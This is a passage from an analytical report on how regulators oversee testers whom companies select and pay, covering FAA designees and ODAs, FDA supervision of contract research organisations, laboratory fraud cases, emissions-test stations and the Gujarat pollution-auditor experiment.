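Some in the industry think the FAA is nevertheless getting rid of DERs. Gary Leff argues this in an article reproduced in *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, which shares his worry. He points to a line in the 2025 order under which an ODA applicant is expected to significantly reduce the number of individual designees doing the work it wants to bring into its ODA. He takes this as the start of a phase-out and argues that small firms would suffer most because they rely on consultant DERs to get designs approved.

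This probably reads too much into the line, which concerns functions that an applicant is moving into its own unit. An airline without an ODA could still hire a consultant for its floor beam. In November 2025, a month after the order came out, the FAA (2025) proposed changes to the training sections of its DER policy. Its August webinar had also listed specialised authority for DERs in fields such as human factors and cybersecurity. The FAA would have little reason to do either if it were about to abolish DERs.

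Leff has a better argument about incentives. A consultant wants to please clients but usually has several, and also needs to stay on good terms with the FAA. The company whose designs a unit member approves also decides that member's pay, performance reviews and promotion. If ODAs gradually take work from consultants, more findings will come from unit members, even if the FAA never formally ends the DER programme. The time needed to set up an ODA adds to this concern, since a small firm can't easily spend two years on it.

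### Supervising the organisations

An FAA organisation management team supervises each ODA holder. Its members need to know how to audit a company as well as judge an engineering report. A 2016 change to the FAA's *Order 8100.15B*, the previous ODA order, gave team members and others taking part in ODA inspections until the end of 2017 to complete audit training, so some had presumably been inspecting companies without it.

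Under that order, the FAA inspected each ODA holder at fixed intervals and wrote annual supervision records. The new order replaces both with checks spread through the year. For these checks, the FAA divides an ODA into eight elements: the procedures manual, records, unit members, training, internal audits, corrective action, continuing duties after approval, and the authorised functions themselves. Most of these concern how the company runs its unit, but the team can still review project data and approvals, which it would need to do to catch a miscalculated design strength for the floor beam.

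The team must complete a minimum set of checks within one to four years. The FAA sets this period based on the complexity of the authorisation and a series of questions about the company's performance, including its culture and how well it corrects problems. New ODA holders start with a two-year period, according to the FAA's *Risk Based Decision Making Process for Minimum ODA Holder Surveillance Activities*. The severity and likelihood formula described earlier then determines how many checks each authorised function needs.

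This seems better than giving a small parts maker and a large aircraft manufacturer the same schedule. But the formula counts unfinished corrective actions, which exist only where someone has found a problem. A company that audits itself thoroughly may therefore appear riskier and attract more FAA attention than one that looks less carefully. The questions about culture may partly offset this. The FAA could also test the formula by checking a few low-scoring functions at random to see whether they have fewer faults.

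A decade earlier, in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (October 2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general had accepted that FAA employees could not watch every part of an industry with more than 200,000 aircraft and 1,600 approved manufacturers. The inspector general criticised the FAA for the staffing gap described earlier and for having no effective way to direct its existing staff towards the greatest risks.

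Ten years after the audit, the 2025 order directly addresses the targeting of risks. It could also help the FAA estimate its staffing needs, although the formula only produces a list of checks and does not add staff to carry them out. If the FAA knows each company's minimum number of checks and how long a check usually takes, it can roughly calculate the staff hours it needs for all 74 holders. The result would be a minimum, because it leaves out unexpected problems and the time engineers spend keeping up their own skills.

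The FAA's scorecard suggests that supervision needs attention. Presenters at the August 2025 webinar reported that ODA holders had lower performance scores in 2024 and more findings of non-compliance, including significant ones. The drop in scores is hard to interpret because the FAA had just replaced a red, yellow and green scale with a five-point one, which the presenters acknowledged might have affected the results. The rise in non-compliance is more worrying because the FAA kept its existing format for collecting those data. However, FAA staff were more involved in projects that year, so they may have found more faults partly because they were looking more closely.

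The move to the new order tests the FAA's capacity. ODA holders had 12 months from the order's effective date to submit revised procedures manuals, and the FAA's teams have 15 months from that date to approve them. Counting from October 1, 2025, the first deadline has passed and the second falls at the start of 2027. A company that submitted late without a good reason risks suspension. According to the FAA, the team's leader must also begin the suspension process if the team can't approve a manual in time. An extension for the company doesn't automatically give the team longer. A company could therefore face suspension partly because the FAA has too few people to review its manual.

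## Supervising contract research organisations

CROs hold no equivalent of an ODA that the FDA could suspend, so the agency supervises them mostly through their customers. A sponsor's contract can make a CRO responsible for part of a study, and the FDA can refuse the drug application that the study supports.

### Putting the sponsor's duties in writing

In trials of experimental drugs, the sponsor has to choose qualified investigators (usually the doctors who run the trial at each site), monitor their work, keep records and warn the FDA about new dangers. Section 312.52 of the federal drug rules lets the sponsor transfer any or all of these duties to a contract research organisation. A sponsor that transfers only some of them must describe each one in writing, but a general written statement is enough if it transfers them all.

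The CRO must follow the rules attached to each duty it has taken on. If it doesn't, it is subject to the same regulatory action as a sponsor, according to the eCFR. Suppose a sponsor hires a CRO to monitor 40 hospitals, and the document transferring duties to the CRO doesn't mention reporting serious side effects to the FDA. If the CRO never visits one of the hospitals, the FDA can act against the CRO. But if nobody reports a patient's death, the sponsor is at fault, even if its managers thought the CRO was handling such reports.

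The FDA usually learns of these arrangements before the trial begins. Its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* require sponsors to name the CRO, identify the study and list the duties transferred in their application to start trials.

This means the FDA does not have to assess every CRO before it opens. The sponsor makes that assessment and has good reason to be careful, since a bad study can ruin its application. But the sponsor may also prefer a CRO whose studies tend to pass.

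Most bioequivalence studies for generic drugs are exempt from the part of the regulations that contains section 312.52, according to GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Under the less extensive rules that apply instead, the company running the study must keep samples of the drugs, obtain the volunteers' informed consent and an ethics review, and report serious side effects. The rules do not specifically require it to follow the study protocol or keep the study records.

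An FDA inspector who finds that a laboratory ignored its protocol therefore usually can't cite this as a violation. The agency can disqualify a doctor who breaks the rules in a trial of an experimental drug, but it can't disqualify a company that runs generic-drug studies. GAO calculated that up to 70 percent of FDA inspections in this area concern studies under the less extensive rules.

The FDA has planned to close the gap since 2020, but by early 2024 it had postponed its proposal five times. The *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, gave January 2026 as the new date and described basic requirements for conducting these studies. FDA officials told GAO that such a change can take up to ten years from start to final rule.

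Citeline's *Data Integrity* reports that, under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, an applicant is responsible for its data even when it contracts out the entire study. For generics, many of the CRO's duties therefore exist only in a private contract, which the sponsor can enforce but the FDA can't.

### A bioequivalence study from contract to submission

Suppose a company wants to sell a generic blood-pressure tablet in the United States and hires a CRO in India to test it. (The case is invented.) Thirty-six volunteers take the generic once and the original once, and staff draw blood 18 times after each dose. This gives the laboratory 36 × 2 × 18 = 1,296 samples to measure. People outside the CRO can check the work at these points:

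1. Before signing the contract, the sponsor can send auditors to the clinic and the laboratory. The FDA is not involved yet, because an exempt study needs no prior application to the agency.
2. An institutional review board, an ethics committee separate from the sponsor and the investigator, reviews the protocol. Its job is to protect the volunteers, so it may not notice that a laboratory method is inaccurate.
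3. The sponsor ships both kinds of tablet, and the CRO sets some aside. The FDA introduced this requirement in its *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993). A later draft guidance from the FDA explains that the CRO must keep enough to repeat all the release tests, which manufacturers run before selling a batch, five times. The FDA can therefore find out later what the sponsor shipped, but not which volunteer swallowed which tablet.
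4. While the clinic gives the doses and draws blood, a monitor from the sponsor can watch and compare the forms with what happened. On days when no monitor comes, only the CRO's staff and the volunteers see it.
5. The laboratory measures the drug in each sample. The sponsor's auditors can compare the instrument's original files with the reported concentrations, and ask why the laboratory discarded or repeated any measurement.
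6. The sponsor's statisticians can recalculate the results before submitting them. They can't leave out failed studies, which the FDA (2009) said it had rarely seen, and generally hadn't known about, before it required companies to submit them.
7. FDA reviewers examine the application. Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, a talk by an FDA official, lists some of the things that make them suspicious, such as volunteers with unusually similar absorption curves. They can ask the company to explain, compare the data with other laboratories' studies of the same drug, and request an inspection.
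8. Inspectors can visit the clinic and the laboratory, generally after the study is over. They can compare the report with the records, but they can't go back and watch the nurses draw blood.

The sponsor has nearly all the early opportunities, and the FDA gets involved late. Someone who swapped samples at the fourth or fifth step would at first have to deceive only people paid by a company that wants the study to pass. The reserve samples are a useful exception because they are physical evidence that the sponsor doesn't hold. But in Yeh's case of the missing third shipment, a site let its customer decide which samples to keep, so even this check depends on the CRO being willing to refuse an instruction.

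### Industrial Bio-Test and Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA has stronger rules for laboratories that test drugs on animals partly because of a fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois. IBT was once the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, more than a third of all such tests in the country's private laboratories.

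In some of IBT's long-term rat studies, staff replaced dead animals with live ones and didn't record it. An assistant toxicologist later testified that he had watched his superior make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. In 1975 IBT sent a draft report to Monsanto, its biggest client, that described one of Monsanto's industrial chemicals as slightly tumour-causing. Monsanto asked IBT to write instead that the chemical did not appear to cause cancer, and IBT did so.

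In 1976 FDA staff noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study and began looking at the company's other work. The agency proposed its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules the same year and issued them in December 1978. IBT was the most notorious reason for the rules, but not the only one. The FDA says its laboratory inspections in the 1970s had found studies that did not follow acceptable practice. In 1983 a federal court convicted three men of fraud in the IBT case, one of whom had moved from Monsanto to IBT and back.

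The FDA's good laboratory practice rules apply to drug companies' own laboratories as well as to contractors. About 800 people attended three sessions on the new rules, according to the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979). They came from 149 sponsor laboratories, 68 contract laboratories, and a few universities and government bodies.

Part 58 of the FDA's regulations requires every laboratory it covers to have a quality assurance unit. Members of the unit may not check a study that they direct or help carry out. They keep a master schedule of the laboratory's studies, inspect each study in progress and report problems to management. They then compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement giving the dates of their inspections.

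Staff must record data promptly, with a date and a signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry has to leave the original readable and give a reason. The laboratory then archives the raw data, the protocol and the report, from which an inspector can reconstruct the study.

The FDA can also disqualify a laboratory, after offering it a hearing. The agency has to establish that the laboratory broke the rules, that this damaged the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have failed or probably would. The FAA has to establish much less to end a DER's designation. Unless the FDA reinstates a disqualified laboratory, it will not consider any study that the laboratory begins after the disqualification.

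GLP would have made the IBT fraud harder. The man who invented the rats' weights would also have had to invent dated and initialled entries, and a quality assurance unit independent of the study would have compared them with the report. But that unit works for the laboratory. If the managers are involved in the fraud, as prosecutors alleged at IBT, its staff are in much the same position as a company DER whose employer wants a signature. Checking the records also might not have settled the argument over how to describe the tumours, which was about what the data meant.

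The fraud at another contractor, Craven Labs, came to light in the 1990s, well after GLP began. ENSSER, a European scientists' network that campaigns against conflicts of interest in safety testing, cites it in arguing that GLP does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. This is correct, since a laboratory can keep perfect records of a badly designed experiment. That is a reason not to rely on GLP alone, but without the original records it requires, investigators would have trouble proving that anyone had invented a result.

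Part 58 doesn't cover studies in people, which is a bigger limitation for the generic tablet. So in most cases the FDA can't disqualify the laboratory that measured the drug in volunteers' blood, although it can disqualify one that fed the drug to rats.

### What FDA inspections cover

The FDA inspects research through its Bioresearch Monitoring programme. The agency's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 1,076 inspections whose results it finalised that year, for drugs, medical devices and other products. Of these, 609 covered clinical investigators, 137 covered bioequivalence and related studies, 99 covered sponsors and CROs, and 44 covered laboratories under the GLP rules. The pace seems to have held up, as *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports more than 1,000 inspections before fiscal year 2025 had ended.

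The FDA puts each inspection in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means that inspectors found nothing important, "voluntary action indicated" leaves the site to correct its own problems, and "official action indicated" means serious deficiencies that call for regulatory action. The figures for bioequivalence and related studies are as follows:

| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
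|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections finalised | 208 | 25 | 42 | 133 | 137 |
| No action indicated | 166 | 18 | 25 | 100 | 73 |
| Voluntary action indicated | 40 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 63 |
| Official action indicated | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remote assessments completed | 41 | 77 | 90 | 70 | 48 |

Inspections fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and have since recovered to about two-thirds of the 2020 figure. The share in which inspectors found problems rose from about a quarter in 2023 to nearly half in 2024. The work may have got worse, or the FDA may have got better at choosing which sites to inspect, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

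The single official action in 2024 is not very reassuring because, as explained above, the rules for most generics give inspectors little to cite. A study can therefore have serious problems without its site being placed in the worst class.

Even where the rules apply, reviewers at headquarters often choose a milder classification than inspectors recommend. From 2012 to 2020, they downgraded nearly 60 percent of the clinical research inspections that inspectors had recommended for official action. Only 3 percent of all clinical research inspections in that period received that classification. Six of the 15 inspectors whom GAO interviewed felt that some sites were not being held to account.

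FDA officials replied, reasonably, that a site may find a missing document after the inspector leaves, and that a vaguely worded protocol may permit what the inspector objected to. The class also matters less than it seems, because reviewers can exclude doubtful data whatever class the site receives. A preliminary FDA analysis found that reviewers recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more in 21 percent of brand-name applications that involved inspections between 2015 and 2019. The rate of official action is therefore a poor measure of how often inspections change a decision.

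No law requires the FDA to inspect any research site, and nobody can calculate what proportion it visits because there is no complete list. The FDA learns of most sites from drug applications. A generic application usually contains one or two bioequivalence studies, and staff decide case by case whether to inspect, considering the drug's risk and the date of the last visit. An application for a brand-name drug may involve hundreds of investigators. Software ranks them on 23 risk factors, and reviewers generally choose three to five to inspect.

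Location also affects which sites are inspected. About half the inspections of bioequivalence and related studies take place abroad, often in India. For brand-name drugs, partial data show that about two-thirds of investigators are abroad, yet most inspections of investigators happen in the United States. Officials told GAO that American results show how a drug works alongside American medical care, and that domestic trips make better use of limited resources. The first is a good reason for treating some results as more important, but neither has much to do with where records are likely to be false.

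The FDA had only about 100 of these inspectors when GAO studied the programme, and it can take up to a year before a new one works alone. From 2018 to mid-2023, the agency failed to finish about 30 percent of one common type of inspection within the requested time.

Remote assessments, in which staff examine documents and hold video meetings, save travel but not necessarily time. Seven of the 15 inspectors said that getting and reading the documents could take at least as long as a visit. Some also pointed out that the delay gives a site time to edit its records or create new ones. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to demand records before an inspection or instead of one, which should reduce delays. Even so, a dishonest laboratory would find it easier to hide problems when sending files than during a visit.

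### What the international guideline asks of sponsors

Since inspectors see so little, much depends on how well sponsors supervise the companies they hire. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, publishes the E6 guideline on running clinical trials. The FDA adopted the third revision in September 2025. Its *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)* (2025) lists clearer responsibilities for sponsors and investigators among the main changes. The guidance is not binding, so companies may use other methods that satisfy the law.

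The guideline uses "service provider" for CROs and other contractors. The ICH text asks the sponsor to:

- assess whether the provider is suitable before choosing it
- document the agreement before the work starts, and update it if the work changes significantly
- obtain the provider's consent to audits and government inspections, including direct access to original records
- have access to information such as the provider's procedures and performance figures
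- oversee important work, including anything the provider subcontracts

The provider should manage the quality of its work and report incidents that might affect the results or the participants' safety.

The last item on the sponsor's list matters for the generic tablet if the Indian CRO ran the clinic but sent the blood to another laboratory. The sponsor might never have dealt with that laboratory, even though it produced the most important numbers. Under the guideline, the sponsor should oversee it as well.

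Under the ICH guideline, as in the American rules, the sponsor remains responsible for any task it doesn't transfer. ICH also leaves the sponsor with ultimate responsibility for the tasks it does transfer, including the reliability of the data, whereas Section 312.52 stresses the CRO's liability. The two are compatible, since the FDA can take action against a CRO for failing to monitor a hospital and still reject the sponsor's application because the data are unreliable.

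The guideline calls for supervision to match the risk. It also encourages sponsors to analyse data from all their sites together to find unusual sites. This analysis works well for a trial in 200 hospitals, but a bioequivalence study may have one clinic and one laboratory, which leaves little to compare. The sponsor of such a study would do better to spend the money on examining the laboratory's original files.

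Under one provision, a sponsor's auditors should be independent of the trial they examine, but regulators should not routinely ask for their reports, though they may if, for example, they suspect serious violations. This is meant to encourage auditors to write more frankly, since the FDA won't read every criticism. But a sponsor that discovers bad work may quietly switch to another CRO while other sponsors go on using the first one. A regulator could leave ordinary audit reports private and still require sponsors to report suspected fabrication at once.

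### Registering research companies in India

Since April 1, 2025, an amendment to India's clinical trial rules has required CROs to register with the national drug regulator before running clinical trials or bioequivalence studies in the country. The regulator can inspect a company before registering it. Registration lasts five years, but the regulator can suspend or cancel it during that time.

The most obvious benefit is a complete list of companies, which lets a regulator choose some to visit at random, including those it would not have noticed through an application or complaint, and count how many it has never visited. The regulator can also stop a bad company from taking on new work for any client, whereas the FDA has to deal with studies that sponsors have already paid for.

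FDA officials told GAO that a register would be an inefficient use of resources. One of the agency's databases has recorded more than 350,000 clinical investigators since the 1990s, and many of them take part in only one study. This is a good argument against registering every doctor, but a weak one against registering CROs and their laboratories, which do the same work year after year. In that respect they are more like drug factories, which the FDA already registers (about 4,800 in 2022) and must inspect according to risk. The yearly notice from generic-drug sites would be a natural starting point for a CRO register.

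It is too early to know whether India's new system improves the data. Some doubt is reasonable because India's 2019 rules already required centres that ran bioequivalence studies to register. Five of the six research companies in Ren's list of FDA data-integrity notices since 2011 were in India, including Synapse in 2024 and Raptim in 2025. The list doesn't show that registration failed, because some of the rejected studies may have predated the 2019 rules and India does a great deal of this work. But a registration inspection mainly shows whether a company has suitable rooms, equipment, staff and procedures, and a laboratory with all of these can still swap blood samples.

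### Monitoring laboratories across borders

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an older system for safety tests on chemicals, pesticides and medicines. Under its 1981 decision on the mutual acceptance of data, a member government must accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice (GLP). A company therefore doesn't have to repeat the same rat study for each member country.

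Each government must run a programme that inspects laboratories and audits their studies. In many countries, laboratories that pass receive a certificate or a statement of compliance from the authority. The United States inspects its laboratories but does not license them. Officials from other countries periodically evaluate each national programme, which gives those countries a reason to trust inspections they didn't carry out. Some countries outside the OECD, including India, have joined the arrangement.

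The system covers laboratory and field studies but not trials in people, so it would not help with the volunteers' blood samples. For trials in people, the FDA exchanges documents with regulators in Europe, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. In 2022 it received 20 documents about 11 applications and shared 76 documents about 52 applications. But officials told GAO that the FDA can't accept other countries' clinical research inspections in place of its own, because each country applies different requirements. Governments would have to agree on a common standard for these trials before they could divide up the inspections.

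### What a licence would add

A licence would be of limited use against a CRO that the FDA has already caught fabricating data, because rejecting its studies is a severe penalty. In one case that Ren describes, the agency refused all the studies from one site and required companies to repeat them at other CROs. It also stopped rating some generics already on the market as equivalent to the original drugs. Few sponsors would hire that CRO again. The FDA can also add people and firms to its debarment list, but only after they are convicted of a federal felony connected with drug approval.

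A licence would be more useful against carelessness. Rejecting every study is too harsh for a laboratory that keeps poor records, and a request to improve may be too mild. A regulator that issues licences can attach conditions, require another inspection within six months or stop new studies while the current ones finish. The penalty also falls on the CRO, so sponsors who hired it in good faith don't have to pay to repeat their studies.

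Sponsors may treat a CRO's certificate as proof of quality and check less themselves. A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a large CRO that is running dozens of studies, much as the FAA may hesitate to suspend a large manufacturer's ODA. Visits to approve new applicants also leave inspectors less time to examine suspicious studies.

The FDA would probably benefit more from a rule requiring generic-drug studies to follow their protocols and keep their records than from licensing CROs. Without such a rule, the agency would have little basis for suspending a licence. Once the rule exists, the cheapest useful addition is a compulsory register of CROs and their laboratories, with a few random inspections each year. Full licensing, with a visit before a CRO's first study, makes sense only if Congress also pays for the inspectors.

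## Choosing who selects and pays the tester

Even if CROs were registered or licensed, sponsors would still choose and pay them, much as manufacturers hire consultant DERs. In both systems, a tester who reports unfavourable results to a customer may lose that customer's business.

When companies choose and pay their own testers, this can affect the results even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a sample joint breaks just below the required strength, and the engineer suspects that the test rig was misaligned. Repeating the test is reasonable. But an engineer who looks for faults in the rig only after a failure will approve weaker joints over time without making up any numbers. Companies can also switch from strict testers to lenient ones, so lenient testers may end up with most of the work even if no tester changes their standards.

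### When honesty pays

A tester who cares only about money will report a failure honestly if

p × L > V

Here p is the probability that someone catches a false pass, L is the penalty the tester then suffers, including lost business, and V is the value of the business the tester would lose by honestly failing a product.

In an example with invented numbers, two testers each earn $20,000 a year from every client. A client that fails its test leaves, and a tester caught lying loses its licence and therefore all its clients. For simplicity, the example counts only one year's profit.

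| | Tester with fifty clients | Tester with three clients |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if caught (L) | $1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Expected penalty (p × L) | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Business lost by an honest failure (V) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Does honesty pay? | Yes | No |

If a tester caught lying to keep a client would lose all its business, the chance of being caught has to exceed that client's share of the tester's profit to deter the lie. That share is 2 percent for one of fifty equal clients and 33 percent for one of three. If one of the fifty supplies 40 percent of the profit, the chance of being caught lying for that client has to exceed 40 percent. For an engineer who tests for his or her own employer, the share is 100 percent, so the threat of being sacked for lying is no deterrent if honesty would also get the engineer sacked.

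If the chance of detection is 5 percent, a regulator would have to fine the small tester more than $340,000 to deter it, because the total penalty, including the lost licence, must exceed $400,000. That fine is over five years' profit, and a firm of that size would probably go bankrupt before it paid.

The condition is crude. It ignores conscience, which presumably keeps many testers honest even when dishonesty would earn them more. It also assumes that a tester who honestly fails a product loses only that client. If word got round and five of the large tester's fifty clients left, V would rise to $100,000 and honesty would no longer pay for that tester either. Some lenient decisions are also matters of judgment, such as where on an engine a test bird should strike, and dishonesty in these would be so hard to prove that p might be close to zero.

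### Competition among vehicle-testing stations

New York State relies on private garages, dealers and petrol stations to test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a tester can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by offering a discount. The fee is small compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs, an estimated $2,200 a year for one common model.

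*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined all 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 of these stations carried out from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. Pass rates were also higher at stations with more rivals nearby, by about 0.09 percentage points for each additional station within 0.2 miles, after controlling for the neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this is equivalent to turning a little over one failure in a hundred into a pass.

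Bribery doesn't seem to be the explanation, since inspectors mostly earn hourly wages and undercover operations have rarely found them taking bribes. Inspectors who move to another station also tend to adopt its pass rate, which suggests that the business sets the standard.

The researchers didn't decide where stations opened, and this limits what the study can prove. Stations might cluster in places where people look after their cars better, in which case the cars would pass more often without any cheating. Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that would distinguish cheating from such explanations:

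- Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from before model year 2001 and only one on newer cars. The link with competition appeared on the older cars, where cheating was easier, and almost vanished on the newer ones.
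- Owners of luxury cars switch stations less readily, and competition made no clear difference to their pass rates.

It is hard to think of a difference between neighbourhoods that would produce all three patterns. Even so, the researchers say their results don't definitively establish causation, because local conditions may influence both the number of stations and the test results. The data also don't show which particular cars stations passed falsely.

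New stations fit the three-client example fairly well. They had few customers, and about three-quarters closed within two years, so they had less to lose. Their pass rates rose more steeply with competition than those of established stations. But new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, so inexperience or small size alone doesn't make a station lenient.

An established station has hundreds of customers, so under the simple condition losing one should hardly matter. But the chance of being caught over any one car was also tiny, because the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, compared with roughly seven million tests a year. That year it revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of 109.

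Local competition probably accounts for only a small part of the false passes. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, compared with about two million recorded failures. They cite earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Competition may also matter over longer distances, since a station with no rival within 0.2 miles may still worry about one a mile away.

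### Who pays for a drug trial

Drug research offers much more evidence on who pays, though not all of it concerns the testers. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, gives the risk ratio as 1.34, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.51. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results. The usual checks for poor trial methods did not explain the difference.

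This kind of comparison can mislead because companies may simply invest in better drugs. The results also varied in ways that made them hard to combine, and Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that the reviewers could not pool the 19 papers that reported the size of a drug's effect.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses the first problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across many antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective relative to the other treatments in a trial when its maker sponsored that trial.

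Most of the difference seems to come from publication. Companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well, whereas the link between a drug's results and publication was weak when its maker was not involved. Oostrom found little sign that the people running the trials had biased them through the features she could observe, such as the dose, the length of the trial, and the patients' age and initial severity of illness. These features explained about 4 percent of the difference, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be 45 percent.

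Nobody knows how many trials stayed in company files, so Oostrom estimated the effect of the missing ones. She could find results for only 23 percent of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials were missing for every one she had, and the missing ones resembled the unpublished trials she could see, selective publication would account for about 90 percent of the sponsorship effect. A more cautious calculation gives about 50 percent. Both estimates rest on strong assumptions, but they are consistent with her finding that the effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other disclosure rules changed at around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

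These results may not apply to other kinds of medicine. Kush Dhody, the president of a CRO, made this point to Drug Discovery News, and added that the study can't capture every unpublished trial. Evidence from other fields is mixed:

- Among 409 heavily cited trials with industry money, 92 percent of those that industry funded alone favoured its product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding, according to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*.
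- In 82 industry-sponsored trials of antibody drugs, *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* found favourable results in 81 percent where the funder controlled the data and publication, and in 63 percent where it did not.
- *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found positive main results in 47 percent of industry-funded trials and 37 percent of unfunded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

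The right remedy for a regulator depends on whether the bias comes from the measurements or from the choice of what to publish. Assigning CROs to sponsors by lottery would not stop a company from running four honest trials and publishing only the best. Requiring companies to report every trial, as the FDA does with failed bioequivalence studies, would help. But that requirement would not reveal whether a laboratory had swapped blood samples. To address that problem, the regulator has to consider who hires the laboratory.

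### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who selects and pays the tester comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

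Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

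1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the staff would visit. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
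4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported airborne dust within the legal limit at 93 percent of these plants, and between three-quarters of the limit and the limit at 73 percent. The back-checks found that 59 percent were over the limit. An auditor who wants to avoid attention would naturally choose a reading slightly below the limit, and real chimneys rarely produce such readings so consistently.

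Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it was randomly assigned. The new system's higher readings therefore did not come simply from more honest auditors joining it. The difference also suggests that the false readings were largely deliberate, because a firm with an unconscious bias, or without the skill to measure properly, could hardly have made those errors under only one system.

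About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70 percent of the time.

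The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if one caps the highest 1 percent of readings. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

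The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had only 473 plants, too few to test the changes separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor paid a higher flat fee but facing no risk of a back-check could take the money and keep inventing readings. If auditors faced back-checks but weren't assigned to plants, they would still compete for plants that wanted leniency.

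Only the accuracy bonus began later than the rest of the package, and reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as it started. This suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, and no comparison group had the rest of the package without the bonus. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for the package as a whole than for any one of its parts.

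### Comparing the remedies

The five rules below are meant to weaken different parts of the link between a test result and the tester's income.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the tester | Shopping for a lenient tester | Secret payments |
| A central pool pays the fee | Withholding or raising the fee to influence a result | The company's choice of tester |
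| Testers rotate | Indefinite repeat business from one client | The company's choice of the next tester |
| Pay can't depend on the result | A bonus for a pass | The hope of another contract |
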